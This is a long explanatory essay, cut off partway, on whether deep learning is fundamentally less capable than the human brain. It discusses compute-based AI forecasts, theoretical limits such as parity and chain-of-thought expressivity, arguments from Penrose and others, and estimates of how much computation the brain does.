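# Is deep learning fundamentally less capable than the human brain? How to judge the gap and estimate its cost in compute

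## What the question is and why forecasters express it in compute

Deep learning is the method behind most present-day artificial intelligence. Engineers build an artificial neural network, a mathematical function with many layers and up to trillions of adjustable numbers, and train it by changing those numbers a little at a time to reduce its errors. The human brain also learns largely by changing connections, the synapses between its nerve cells. Researchers have disagreed for decades about whether a network with enough computing power could do whatever a brain does, or whether the brain relies on something that networks lack. The answer affects when, if ever, AI will match people at every kind of task, and forecasters have mostly tried to express it as an amount of computation.

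Artificial neural networks resemble the brain, but only loosely. A brain has about 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. The neuroscientists in Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* stress how varied those neurons are. They carry information in the pattern and frequency of their firing as well as in whether they fire, and slow-acting chemicals called neuromodulators change how whole regions behave over seconds to minutes. An artificial neuron adds up its weighted inputs and passes the sum through a simple function.

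The learning rules differ too. In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb pointed out that neural pathways strengthen with use, a change that depends only on what happens at the connection itself. Deep networks use backpropagation, in which the computer runs an example through the network, measures the error at the output, works backwards layer by layer to calculate how much each weight contributed to it, and adjusts every weight accordingly. This procedure did not come directly from neuroscience. Networks also need far more experience than people do, and may train on billions of words or images, more than a person could get through in a lifetime.

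None of this shows how capable either system can become. With a different learning rule, a network might need ten times as many operations as the brain, a billion times as many, or no more than the brain uses. Forecasters need a common unit to estimate which of these is right.

### The basic quantities

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on real-valued numbers, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.2. The number of FLOP measures how much computation is done, while FLOP/s measures how fast, in operations per second.

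An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so three orders of magnitude are a factor of 1,000. Figures in this subject run to 10¹⁵ (a one followed by fifteen zeros) and far beyond. They are often uncertain by several orders of magnitude, so a factor of two rarely matters.

A parameter is one adjustable weight in a network, and a large network can have billions of them. People often compare a parameter to a synapse. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra noted that in the simplest designs each parameter performs about one multiplication and one addition every time data passes through the network. Doubling the parameters in these designs therefore doubles the arithmetic. Image-recognition networks do much more arithmetic per parameter, while "mixture-of-experts" models do less because they use only a fraction of their parameters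 on each pass.

Running compute is the amount of computation a finished model, or a brain, does per second of activity. A simple network with a trillion parameters uses two FLOP per parameter each time data passes through it, so at ten passes a second its running compute is 2 × 10¹² × 10, or 2 × 10¹³ FLOP/s.

Training compute is the total number of operations used to produce a model. Training happens once, however many copies of the model are later run. OpenAI's GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, according to Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). The largest training run that the research organisation Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the central figure in Cotra's forecast, would need about 16,000 years to perform that many operations. What counts as training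 for a brain is open to dispute. In an interview with Quanta Magazine, the computational neuroscientist Leo Kozachkov raised the question of whether to count an individual's lifetime of learning or the hundreds of millions of years of evolution before it.

Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained from better algorithms since some reference year. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) measured such gains by training models on combinations of each year's public model recipe and each year's public text collection, from 2019 to 2025, and scoring them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, one FLOP in 2025 was equivalent to about 44 in 2019. A forecaster who counts only model designs would use 3.7 instead.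 The paper's largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, a fifty-millionth of Grok 4's total, so the gains for frontier models could be quite different.

### Why compute serves as the common unit

Forecasters can count compute. Chips have rated speeds, so an analyst who knows roughly how many chips a company used, for how long and how efficiently, can estimate the FLOP in a training run without knowing what the model can do.

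Energy is a less useful measure than compute because it depends on the efficiency of the chips as well as the method. A more efficient chip would use less power to do the same calculation. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while the largest AI data centres approach a gigawatt, as much as fifty million brains, but a single data centre can run many copies of a model at once.

Forecasters can also extrapolate trends in compute. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. AI chips have delivered 49 percent more performance per dollar each year since 2023. Most of the difference between those two rates comes from higher spending, as training costs have been rising 3.5-fold a year. A thousandfold increase in training compute would take a little over four years at the fivefold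 rate, but about 17 years if budgets stopped growing and only the chips improved.

The remaining reason is that more compute can often make up for a less efficient method. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) described how computation replaced some of the programmers' ingenuity in machine reading. Good programs for reading printed text appeared when ordinary computers reached 10 MIPS (million instructions per second), and they relied on hand-built detectors for parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from examples, and the best of the later ones learned everything that way.

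Cotra applied this reasoning to transformative AI, meaning AI with an effect on the world comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Cotra used the date when somebody could afford the compute to train such AI as a proxy for the date when it would arrive. In an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Cotra acknowledged that this proxy could mislead in either direction. Specialised models might transform the economy before anyone could afford to train a single general one, or the chips might be ready before the data and training environments were.

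The ability gained from a given amount of compute also changes over time. In November 2026 OpenAI published figures on how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the prediction error and found that it fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Epoch AI gives one steady growth rate for training compute over the whole period. So either OpenAI's newest models were trained with far more compute than the general trend implies, or each FLOP now reduces error more, and we can't tell which from the error figures alone.

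### Three shapes a gap can take

Suppose a network can match a person on some task, but only by using 1,000 times the brain's compute. We can conclude little from that ratio without knowing how it changes on harder tasks.

The gap might stay the same from job to job. Moravec's example was a general-purpose computer, which may use ten or more times the resources of a machine specialised for one job. If that overhead is the same for every job, it delays the forecast date by a fixed number of years. That number is the orders of magnitude in the overhead divided by the orders of magnitude gained per year. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil used this arithmetic to argue that errors of whole orders of magnitude in the estimate for the brain would move the predicted date by relatively few years. He reckoned that a factor of 100 was about six years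 of hardware progress.

The multiple might instead grow with the difficulty of the task. Suppose two people are looking up a name in a directory. One opens it in the middle and uses the alphabetical order to discard half of the remaining names at each step, while the other reads every entry. With 1,000 names, the first person needs about 10 looks and the second up to 1,000, a multiple of 100. With a million names, they need about 20 and up to a million, a multiple of 50,000. Someone who measured the gap on the small directory and assumed it was fixed would underestimate it by a factor of 500 on the large one. If the multiple grows, success on easy tasks is weak evidence about when success on hard ones will come, and a forecaster has to specify how hard the hardest necessary task is. The multiple could also grow faster than it does in the directory example. If it rose tenfold with every extra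 step in a plan, it would reach 10³⁰ for a thirty-step plan, which is finite but would require more compute than anyone could obtain in practice.

It is also possible that no finite amount of compute would be enough. For example, suppose a staircase has a switch at each end, and its lamp should be lit when exactly one switch is up. A one-layer network gives each switch a weight, adds the weights of the switches that are up, and lights the lamp if the total exceeds a threshold. With both switches down, the total is zero and the lamp must be off, so the threshold is at least zero. Each switch alone must light the lamp, so each weight exceeds the threshold. But then the two weights together also exceed it, and the lamp is wrongly lit when both switches are up. No amount of training can fix this, but adding a second layer does, with only a few more parameters. If the gap between networks and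 brains is of this kind, extrapolating compute can't give a date, and the forecast becomes a guess about when somebody will find the missing method.

The gap is a difference in degree if a fixed, attainable multiple of compute would close it. It is a difference in kind if no finite amount would close it or, for practical purposes, if closing it would take more compute than anyone could ever obtain. If the required multiple grows, the gap can be either, depending on how fast the multiple grows and how hard the task is. Much of the disagreement described in the later steps is about growing multiples, though the people arguing tend to present it as a choice between a fixed multiple and a gap that no amount of compute can close.

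### From hardware comparisons to the cost of training

Early forecasts estimated only the compute needed to run a program as capable as the brain. In the early 1970s Moravec found that the laboratory's mainframe was much too slow for simple stereo vision in real time, and concluded that matching a whole nervous system was even further out of reach. Moravec's adviser, the AI pioneer John McCarthy, thought existing computers were fast enough and the field lacked theoretical breakthroughs, as Moravec (2004) recalled in *Robot Predictions Evolution*. Moravec's 1978 essay *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* put the hardware shortfall at a factor of one million and suggested that it could be closed in ten years. By 1998 Moravec was scaling up from the retina, the light-sensing tissue of the eye, to estimate 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain, and expected cheap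 machines of that power in the 2020s. Kurzweil multiplied neurons by connections per neuron by signals per second, got 2 × 10¹⁶, and expected $1,000 to buy that much around 2023. Kurzweil called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient", and hoped to obtain the software by scanning brains and copying their design. In the interview with Filan, Cotra objected that this tradition underestimated how hard it is to find the brain's program, even with a computer that could run it. Deep learning finds programs by training, so Cotra's 2020 report estimated the training compute required, with central estimates from about 10³¹ to 10³⁸ FLOP for its main scenarios. The report's headline date, in the 2050s, now looks much too late, and Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, discussed an extrapolation that implies superintelligence within a year.

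Cotra also told Filan that opinion before the report had split into two camps. One thought that a computer as powerful as a brain was already cheap, so human-level AI could come any day. The other thought that deep learning could not get there, so human-level AI was perhaps 70 years off. The first camp assumed a multiple near one and a search that needed little compute, while the second assumed that no attainable amount of compute would be enough. Estimating the compute needed for the search led to a view between these two, in which AI takes considerably more compute than running one brain-sized computer but still arrives within a few decades.

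To judge which part of that range is right, we start with the arguments for a difference in kind, because a sound one would make the rest of the arithmetic pointless. If none succeeds, we estimate how much compute the brain uses, how many times more a network needs to match its ability, and how many times more experience the network needs to learn the same thing. Together these give the compute required for training. This figure holds only if the multiples stay constant, so we need to check it against the evidence on whether they grow with scale, and against how AI systems have performed in areas where critics said they would fail. We can then use trends in chips, spending and algorithms to estimate when that much compute will be available.

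## Deciding whether the difference could be one of kind

People who think deep learning can't match the brain may mean that no network, whatever its weights, could compute what a brain computes. They may grant that suitable weights exist but doubt that training would find them. Or they may think that a trained network only imitates understanding, so it will fail on tasks that differ from the examples it has copied. These claims are easy to confuse because the same failure can fit all three. If a model gets long multiplications wrong, its design may rule out the right procedure, training may have missed that procedure, or the model may have memorised the answers to similar sums. Evidence for one explanation isn't automatically evidence for the others, so we will take them separately.

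### Whether some network could do what a brain does

The usual argument that the difference is one of degree has three premises: the brain is a physical system, a computer can simulate any physical system as accurately as we like, and a large enough network can approximate any function a computer can calculate. If all three are true, some finite network would respond to any situation in nearly the same way as a given person.

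The premise about networks is the safest of the three. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy, Steifer and Wałęga, 2026) notes that a sufficiently large network of the simplest kind can compute any function that turns a string of 0s and 1s into a single 0 or 1. But the obvious construction gives every possible input its own detector, so the network's size grows exponentially with the length of the input. The human optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each either fires or doesn't, the network would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ detectors, a number with 301,030 digits. Nobody could build such a network, so the theorem alone can't show that the gap is one of degree. Jennifer Lin, who reviewed Cotra's forecast in 2022, objected to using the theorem as evidence that deep learning will reach human-level ability.

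The argument depends more on the premise about simulation. A brain handles those million fibres with about 100 trillion connections, so it doesn't need a separate detector for every pattern. A computer simulating the brain moment by moment would do work in proportion to the number of parts and moments, however many inputs were possible. The argument therefore requires that a computer can simulate the relevant physics of the brain without an unmanageable amount of computation. Quantum mechanics is the main reason for doubt. As far as anyone knows, the resources an ordinary computer needs to simulate a general quantum system grow exponentially with the number of particles. If thought depended on quantum effects across large parts of the brain, an adequate network would still exist in theory, but it could be far too large to build.

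### The case that thought is not computation

The physicist Roger Penrose rejected the simulation premise in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989). His argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. For any consistent system of axioms and mechanical rules of proof that is rich enough for ordinary arithmetic, Gödel showed how to write a true statement about numbers that the system can't prove. Penrose argued that if a mathematician's reasoning were such a system, the mathematician could write that statement for it and see that the statement is true. The mathematician would then have done something the system can't do, which is a contradiction. Penrose concluded that mathematical insight isn't computation. He looked for its source in unknown physics governing the collapse of quantum states, and later placed this physics in microtubules, tiny protein tubes inside neurons.

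The weak step is the claim that the mathematician can see that the statement is true. Gödel's recipe guarantees this only if the system is consistent. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, against an earlier version of the argument, that the mathematician can prove "if the system is consistent, the statement is true", but so can the system. To go further, the mathematician would have to know that a complete description of their own reasoning contains no contradiction, and people don't know that about themselves. Gottlob Frege published axioms for arithmetic that seemed sound to him, and Bertrand Russell then derived a contradiction from them. A computer that reasons well but makes occasional mistakes is in much the same position as a mathematician. The physics has problems as well. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that quantum states of the required kind would break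 down in the warm brain in less than a trillionth of a second, while neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire.

AI has since done a good deal of the work that people associate with mathematical insight. *Enough with all the world-historic milestones* (2026), by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, describes an AI model's solutions to several open problems, including a disproof of Connes' rigidity conjecture and a new lower bound on the arithmetic needed to calculate the permanent, a quantity that resembles the determinant of a matrix. These results don't refute Penrose, because his argument concerns truths that a given formal system can't prove. A program could eventually find any proof within the system by trying every possible proof in turn. But if people do have a non-computable faculty, research mathematics apparently doesn't depend on it very much, so it matters less to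 a forecaster.

Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, make a different argument, from biology. They argue that before an organism can solve a problem, it has to pick out the features of its situation that matter. Nobody can list these features in advance, because they have no property in common and they change from one situation to the next. Searching for them would require first limiting the search, and choosing those limits would raise the same problem again, without end. An algorithm escapes this regress only because a programmer has already framed the problem for it. Organisms, even bacteria, cope without a programmer, so Jaeger and colleagues conclude that organisms can do something no algorithm, and therefore no computer, can. They trace this ability to the way living things constantly rebuild themselves. In their view, an organism that must do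 this to stay alive has goals of its own, and some things therefore matter to it.

They also attack the simulation premise directly. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing defined computation by modeling a person who calculates by rote. Jaeger and colleagues think it is a mistake to treat that definition as a description of brains, let alone of all physics. They add that physical processes are generally neither discrete nor deterministic in the way algorithms are. And even if we can approximate a process by computation, the process itself may not be a computation.

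I think that last point is correct but has little bearing on what machines can do. A simulated chess player can win a game, even though a simulated storm doesn't make anyone wet. Jaeger and colleagues accept that an algorithm can "superficially" mimic the way organisms find what is relevant, and deny only that it can capture the whole process. A forecaster needs to know how good the mimicry can get, and their argument that it will be incomplete doesn't provide an estimate of that.

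The regress argument also seems to rule out too much. An organism starts with inherited senses and drives, which make some things stand out before it has learned anything. A trained network gets a comparable start from its data. Jaeger and colleagues anticipate this reply and count training as a frame that somebody supplied from outside, even where the framing is indirect. But somebody always chose the training, so by that rule no success by a network could count against their argument. People don't have a general method for finding what is relevant either, and they often overlook important things.

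None of these replies proves that a computer can simulate a brain, and nobody has simulated a human brain in enough detail to settle the matter. Still, neither Penrose nor Jaeger and colleagues have identified a human ability that we know a computer can't reproduce. The simulation premise could be false, but I see no good reason to expect that.

### A finite cost that nobody could pay

Even if everything the brain does is computable, a particular kind of machine might need an impossible number of parts to do it. The staircase lamp, which had to be lit when exactly one of its two switches was up, is a small example. Suppose there are 100 switches instead, and the lamp must be lit whenever an odd number are up. Computer scientists call this function parity.

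We could try to build the circuit from two layers of simple parts. Each detector in the first layer checks whether certain switches are in certain positions, and the second layer lights the lamp if any detector responds. Suppose one detector doesn't check switch 37. If somebody flips that switch while the detector is responding, it will keep responding and the lamp will stay lit. But the flip changes the number of switches that are up from odd to even, so the lamp should go out. Every detector must therefore check all 100 switches, and so recognises exactly one arrangement. Half of the 2¹⁰⁰ arrangements have an odd number of switches up, so the circuit needs 2⁹⁹ detectors, or about 6 × 10²⁹, and each extra switch doubles that number. If each detector performs one operation, computing the lamp's state once takes over 1,000 times as many operations as the entire training run of Grok 4.

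Adding a few layers reduces the number of parts needed, but that number still grows exponentially. Johan Håstad proved in the 1980s that, for any fixed number of layers *d*, the exponent is proportional to the (*d* − 1)th root of the number of switches. With three layers that is the square root, so a circuit for 10,000 switches again has an exponent on the order of 100.

But we can also go along the row one switch at a time, tracking only whether the count so far is odd or even. Combining that record with the next switch takes four simple parts (an OR, a NOT and two ANDs). We do this 99 times, so 396 parts are enough to compute the same function that the other design computes with 6 × 10²⁹.

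At 100 switches, the gap is in practice a difference in kind, even though a finite number of extra parts would close it. A compute forecast would give no sign that the method was the wrong one.

The limit also depends on which components we allow in the network. Current language models use a network design called the transformer, which processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). A mechanism called attention lets the calculation at one position use a weighted average of information from other positions. Early proofs that transformers can't compute parity assumed a simplified attention that picks out a single position. Kozachinskiy and colleagues studied ordinary attention and proved that two layers is the minimum for computing parity. They also constructed a four-layer transformer that computes parity using only features that practical designs can have.

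One layer fails because parity is so sensitive. With *n* switches, flipping any one of them changes the answer. For a function that a one-layer transformer can compute, the average number of switches that would each change the answer if flipped grows only about as fast as the square root of *n*, ignoring slower-growing factors. At 10,000 switches, that average is roughly 100, compared with 10,000 for parity, and no choice of weights can raise it to 10,000. But a few more layers remove the problem. An impossibility proof applies only to the machine as defined, and may not apply after a modest change to it.

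### What a transformer can do when it writes before answering

Transformers have a more serious limit on tasks that require many steps in order. Each pass through a transformer uses a fixed number of layers, so a longer input adds more parallel computation but no more sequential steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that a transformer that must answer immediately after reading its input can't always track a system through a series of changes, such as a machine that moves between a few internal states according to the symbols it reads. It also can't always tell whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. These limits apply to inputs of unbounded length and assume that certain classes of problems are distinct, which most theorists believe but nobody had proved when the paper appeared.

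The limits change when the model can write intermediate steps (a chain of thought) before it answers. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass, so a result from the last layer can return to the first. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much chains of different lengths add to what the model can compute.

| Written steps for an input of length *n* | For example, if *n* = 1,000 | What the transformer can do |
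|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Only problems that a fixed number of layers can handle |
| In proportion to log *n* | About 10 | Slightly more at best; it still can't find whether a route exists in every network of one-way streets |
| In proportion to *n* | About 1,000 | Follow any machine with a fixed set of internal states |
| In proportion to *n*² | About 1,000,000 | Find whether a route exists between two points |
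| Any fixed power of *n* | 1,000,000,000 for *n*³ | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps bounded by a power of *n* |

In the proof, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one token for each of the machine's steps. The proof assumes an idealised form of attention and a slight generalisation of the usual design. Merrill and Sabharwal warn that a chain whose length is a high power of *n* probably takes too much computation to run in practice.

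Shorter chains take a practical amount of compute. A trillion-parameter model of the simplest design uses about 2 × 10¹² FLOP per token, so a thousand-token chain takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, not counting attention. A brain that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would do that much computation in about two seconds. The brain has loops in its wiring, while a single pass through a transformer has none, and critics could reasonably have taken this for a difference in kind. For tasks like these, writing out the steps reduces the difference to extra compute, which grows in proportion to the number of steps.

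He, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested whether real models depend on their chains in this way in *Ceiling of a Task*. One task resembles tracking five cups as they are shuffled. The model gets a list of shuffles, each drawn from 60 possibilities, and has to give the net result. A guess is right one time in 60. The researchers trained small transformers, mostly with four layers, on lists of 8 to 128 shuffles. Models trained to write the running result after every shuffle solved every length, but fell to chance when this chain was erased before the final answer. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones. Adding layers increased the length at which this happened but didn't prevent it, so getting the answer in a single pass would require a deeper network for every increase in length.

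People mostly can't do these tasks at a glance either. Somebody faced with 100 switches would count along the row. We would learn little about what deep learning can do by comparing a person who can take as many steps as they like with a network that has to answer at once.

### Whether training can find the right weights

Merrill and Sabharwal proved that suitable weights exist by constructing them. Training has to find such weights without the construction. It uses gradient descent, which adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. An old worry is that gradient descent will get stuck at weights that no small change can improve, even though better weights exist.

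Large networks are less likely to get trapped than the picture of a mountain suggests. A walker can move in only two dimensions, while a network has one for each weight. A flat point traps the network only if the error curves upwards in every one of them. As a crude illustration, suppose the error were equally likely to curve up or down in each direction, independently of the others. With only 100 weights, the chance that a flat point is a trap would be about one in 10³⁰. Real curvatures aren't independent, so we shouldn't trust the number, but it shows why experience with low-dimensional landscapes can mislead.

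A more serious problem is that the error may give no clue about which way to adjust the network. Suppose the lamp depends on a hidden selection of the 100 switches, and the network has to work out which ones from examples with the switches set at random. If it has found every relevant switch except one, its answers will be right whenever the missing switch is down and wrong whenever it's up, so it scores 50 percent, the same as guessing. Gradient descent relies on the error falling as the network gets closer to the answer. Here it doesn't fall, so the procedure has almost nothing to guide it through the roughly 10³⁰ possible selections.

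Something similar happens when transformers learn ordinary parity, which depends on every switch. In *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024), Hahn and Rofin found that the error landscape around parity solutions gets steeper when transformers are trained on longer inputs. The landscape hardly changed for majority, the function that depends on whether more than half the switches are on.

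In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026) went further and proved that the weights that compute parity occupy zero volume in the space of all possible weights, so a random starting point will almost certainly miss them. In their experiments, the bias against such functions persisted after training. They describe parity as "provably unlearnable", although transformers can represent it.

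We should be careful with that phrase, because the theorem concerns a network of fixed size that must answer with a fixed margin of confidence on inputs of every length. For long enough inputs, it also covers the function that reports the first symbol, yet language models can repeat the first word of a sentence. The theorem measures how much of the space of possible weights computes a given function, which doesn't tell us how well a trained model will do at the lengths people care about. Kövér and colleagues do establish that a proof about what transformers can represent doesn't settle what they can learn.

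A different learning method can enormously reduce the compute needed to learn something. High-school algebra, for example, solves the hidden-switches problem. Each example gives one equation, and the unknowns are whether each switch is connected to the lamp. A little over 100 examples are usually enough, and solving the equations takes about a million operations, whereas gradient descent would need an impossible amount of compute. If the brain had this sort of advantage on everyday tasks, the gap in learning would be a difference in kind.

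*Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* comes close to this position. It assumes that the brain's learning algorithm is fundamentally different from a deep network's, so we have no reason to expect the two to need the same amount of data or number of parameters. That would be a good reason not to extrapolate from networks to brains, but it doesn't tell us how large the difference is. And people are bad at solving hidden parities by instinct. They solve them with algebra that somebody invented and wrote down, and a model that can write and run programs can use the same algebra.

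Training can also make the problem easier by rewarding intermediate steps. A network that learns to write down "odd" or "even" after each switch only needs to learn a rule that combines the previous word with the next switch. He and colleagues got full accuracy on their shuffling task this way. But this required someone to know the right steps, and for many human skills nobody does. Their other experiments used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and those models depended on their chains just as heavily.

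### Whether anyone knows where to look

Much of the disagreement about training is over an objection Lin raised in the 2022 review. Gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose overall design, or architecture, people have already chosen. If that architecture can't support general intelligence, researchers have to look for another. Lin pointed out that nobody knows how to specify a set of architectures that certainly contains a suitable one and is small enough to search. Even a 1,000-bit description allows about 10³⁰¹ designs, so it doesn't help to say that we could try them all with enough computing power.

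The obvious reply is that evolution produced general intelligence without any understanding of it. Cotra therefore used the computation done by evolving nervous systems as one estimate of how much computation training might require. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in 2021 that even if human brains reason in ways that no current AI can match, re-running all of natural selection should reproduce whatever makes them special.

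Lin answers that we don't know what we would have to re-run. *Frontiers in Evolutionary Computation* (2021) argues that because evolution is so simple and short-sighted, imitating it looks like a promising way to develop general intelligence without fully knowing how to build it. It adds that this simplicity can make us overlook the rich biological and ecological setting in which selection worked. A simulation that left out an important part of that setting might run for as long as evolution did without producing anything more advanced than worms.

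Evolution also searched a different space from the one engineers search now. Selection acted on genomes, and the human genome contains about 750 megabytes of information, far too little to list the strengths of 100 trillion connections. It is more like a set of instructions for growing a brain that can learn. Cotra doubted that researchers could search a similarly compact space soon, because they would have to either understand how genes specify brains or invent an equally good scheme, and because there was very little evidence that gradient descent could search such a space effectively.

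Calling evolution a "blind search" is also misleading. Evolution sampled only a tiny fraction of the possible genomes, and it could build complicated organs because simpler versions were already useful. A chain of useful intermediates led from the first nervous systems to humans, but we don't know whether a search space designed by engineers would contain one. Evolution's success on Earth doesn't tell us how often it would succeed, because we could only be discussing the question on a planet where it had produced intelligence.

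Researchers have advantages over evolution that might save a great deal of computation. They can reward intelligence all the time, whereas natural environments seldom reward it in particular. They can also use abstract simulations that leave out most of biology, and gradient descent learns from each error much more efficiently than natural selection does. Still, I think Lin is right that evolution doesn't give us a firm upper limit on the compute required. It shows that an undirected process can produce general intelligence in the conditions that existed on Earth, and we would need to know which of those conditions mattered before we could estimate the compute needed to repeat the process.

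The objection is weaker against deep learning itself. Researchers can train an architecture without a guarantee that it can support general intelligence, see how well it does, and change whatever seems to be limiting it. Having transformers write intermediate steps was a small change of this kind, and it removed a limit that theorists had established for single-pass transformers. Lin never claimed to have proved that transformers can't reach general intelligence. In a discussion of the review, Lin agreed with a reader's summary that Lin saw roughly a 50 percent chance, and Cotra about a 10 percent chance, that the brain has some essential design that current methods lack and that an imitation of evolution would fail to find. Both numbers were judgements about an unknown design, made before the mathematical results that Aaronson described.

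### Whether pattern recognition can amount to understanding

Many critics accept that networks perform well but say they only recognise patterns and don't understand anything. Karnofsky replied that there may be no deep or stable line between pattern recognition and understanding, and that what we call true understanding might just be very good pattern recognition. He noted that people who appear to understand a subject often reason poorly in unfamiliar situations, so complete understanding may be more of an ideal than something humans have. He was also unimpressed by the critics' record of predicting what would be difficult for AI.

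This reply requires critics to explain what difference a lack of understanding would make, though it doesn't show that networks understand things. Some critics may mean that a network has no conscious experience of grasping an idea. They could be right, but a network without experience might still do everything that a person does, and then its lack of experience wouldn't affect a forecast of abilities. The claim that networks lack understanding matters here only if it implies that they will fail at something people can do.

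We can test whether a network has learned a rule or only stored patterns by keeping the rule the same, changing the length or wording of the problem, and seeing whether performance holds up. Suppose we train a network on additions whose totals stay below 100, and then ask for 99 + 1. A network that has learned to carry digits will get it right and should manage much longer numbers too, while one that has only stored patterns linking particular sums to particular answers will have no pattern for this one. Lin gave addition as an example of a task where the simplest networks fail, because they don't extend what they learn to numbers with more digits than they have seen. Lin didn't claim that the example settled the matter for more complex designs, but the same test works for them too.

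We can also test whether a model's written chain of thought contributes to its answer, or whether the model has already picked the answer by association. He and colleagues erased the chains of openly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, and accuracy fell by between 52 and 82 percentage points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as erasing them, while shuffling whole sentences didn't lower it at all. So on these problems the models relied heavily on the content of the chain, but they didn't need its sentences in logical order to give their final answers, because a finished chain often contains enough information for the model to read off the answer in one more pass. The experiment doesn't show that the chain accurately describes how the model reached its answer, and He and colleagues' theorems don't require it to.

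Solutions to open problems are harder for sceptics to explain, because a model can't have copied the disproof of a conjecture that nobody had disproved. The model may have recombined techniques from its training data, but human mathematicians also build most of their proofs from existing techniques. If recombination can produce results like these, we can no longer predict what networks will be unable to do by calling what they do mere pattern recognition.

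The evidence could still go against Karnofsky. Suppose someone specified in advance a change that leaves a task about as easy for people as before, such as renaming the objects in a puzzle or adding an irrelevant fact. If networks failed after that change, and kept failing at nearly the same rate through several large increases in compute and variety of training data, I would take that as good evidence of a stable difference between what people do and what networks do. A single embarrassing mistake wouldn't be enough, because people make those too. The critics should be equally specific about which successes would change their minds.

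## Estimating how much computation the brain does

None of the arguments that the brain differs in kind from deep learning is strong enough to make it pointless to estimate how much computation the brain does per second. Cotra's forecast used a central figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Other estimates range from about 10¹² to more than 10²¹ FLOP/s, mostly because nobody knows how much of the brain's biology matters to what a person can do.

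### What the figure means

Neurons don't do floating-point arithmetic, so we can't rate a brain the way we rate a chip. A person may need several minutes and a great many neurons to multiply two ten-digit numbers in their head, while a chip does it in a single FLOP. By that measure, a brain manages less than a hundredth of a FLOP/s, but simulating its individual molecules would take around 10⁴³ FLOP/s. An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s could fall almost anywhere between these figures, depending on what the computer has to achieve.

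In *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, Carlsmith (2020) asked how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task that a human brain can, given the right software. One of the report's examples was reviewing a paper for *Nature* within a week. The computer only has to match the brain's results, so it needn't work like a brain or be conscious. Carlsmith noted in a shorter summary, Open Philanthropy's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes*, that the computer does have to be able to learn, because people can learn new tasks.

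An estimate of this kind can show that an amount of compute is enough, but not that it is the minimum. Carlsmith compared it to counting the bricks in an existing bridge, which could perhaps have been built with fewer. Such an estimate also assumes that the right software is available and that the computer has enough memory and fast enough connections between its parts.

Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts and found no consensus. His report uses four methods, which start from the brain's mechanisms, the functions of particular regions, the physics of computing, and the amount of data that moves around the brain.

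### Counting the signals between neurons

Carlsmith put the most weight on estimates based on modelling the brain's mechanisms. A neuron receives signals at its synapses, and when its voltage passes a threshold it fires, sending a brief electrical pulse called a spike to thousands of other neurons. What happens inside a cell can affect behaviour only by changing the signals the cell sends. A model that reproduced every cell's signals could therefore leave out most of the chemistry and still do what the brain does.

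The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses. Carlsmith assumed that the average neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second. Earlier forecasters often used much higher rates. Kurzweil, for example, multiplied 10¹⁴ connections by 200 signals a second to get 2 × 10¹⁶, whereas Carlsmith's rates would give 10¹³ to 10¹⁴. The lower rates are easier to defend because each spike uses energy. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Recordings also tend to pick up the busiest cells, which makes the average neuron look more active than it is.

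When a spike arrives at a synapse, it raises or lowers the receiving neuron's voltage by an amount that depends on the strength of the synapse. The simplest model adds one number to another, which takes one FLOP. The real effect rises and fades over time, and the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP to model this. Carlsmith allowed up to 100 FLOP, to cover other complications.

| | Low | Middle | High |
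|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes reaching each synapse per second | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| FLOP per spike at a synapse | 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Total FLOP/s | 10¹³ | about 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁷ |

The middle column shows the midpoint of each range, measured in orders of magnitude. Its total matches Carlsmith's best guess for running a model of this general type.

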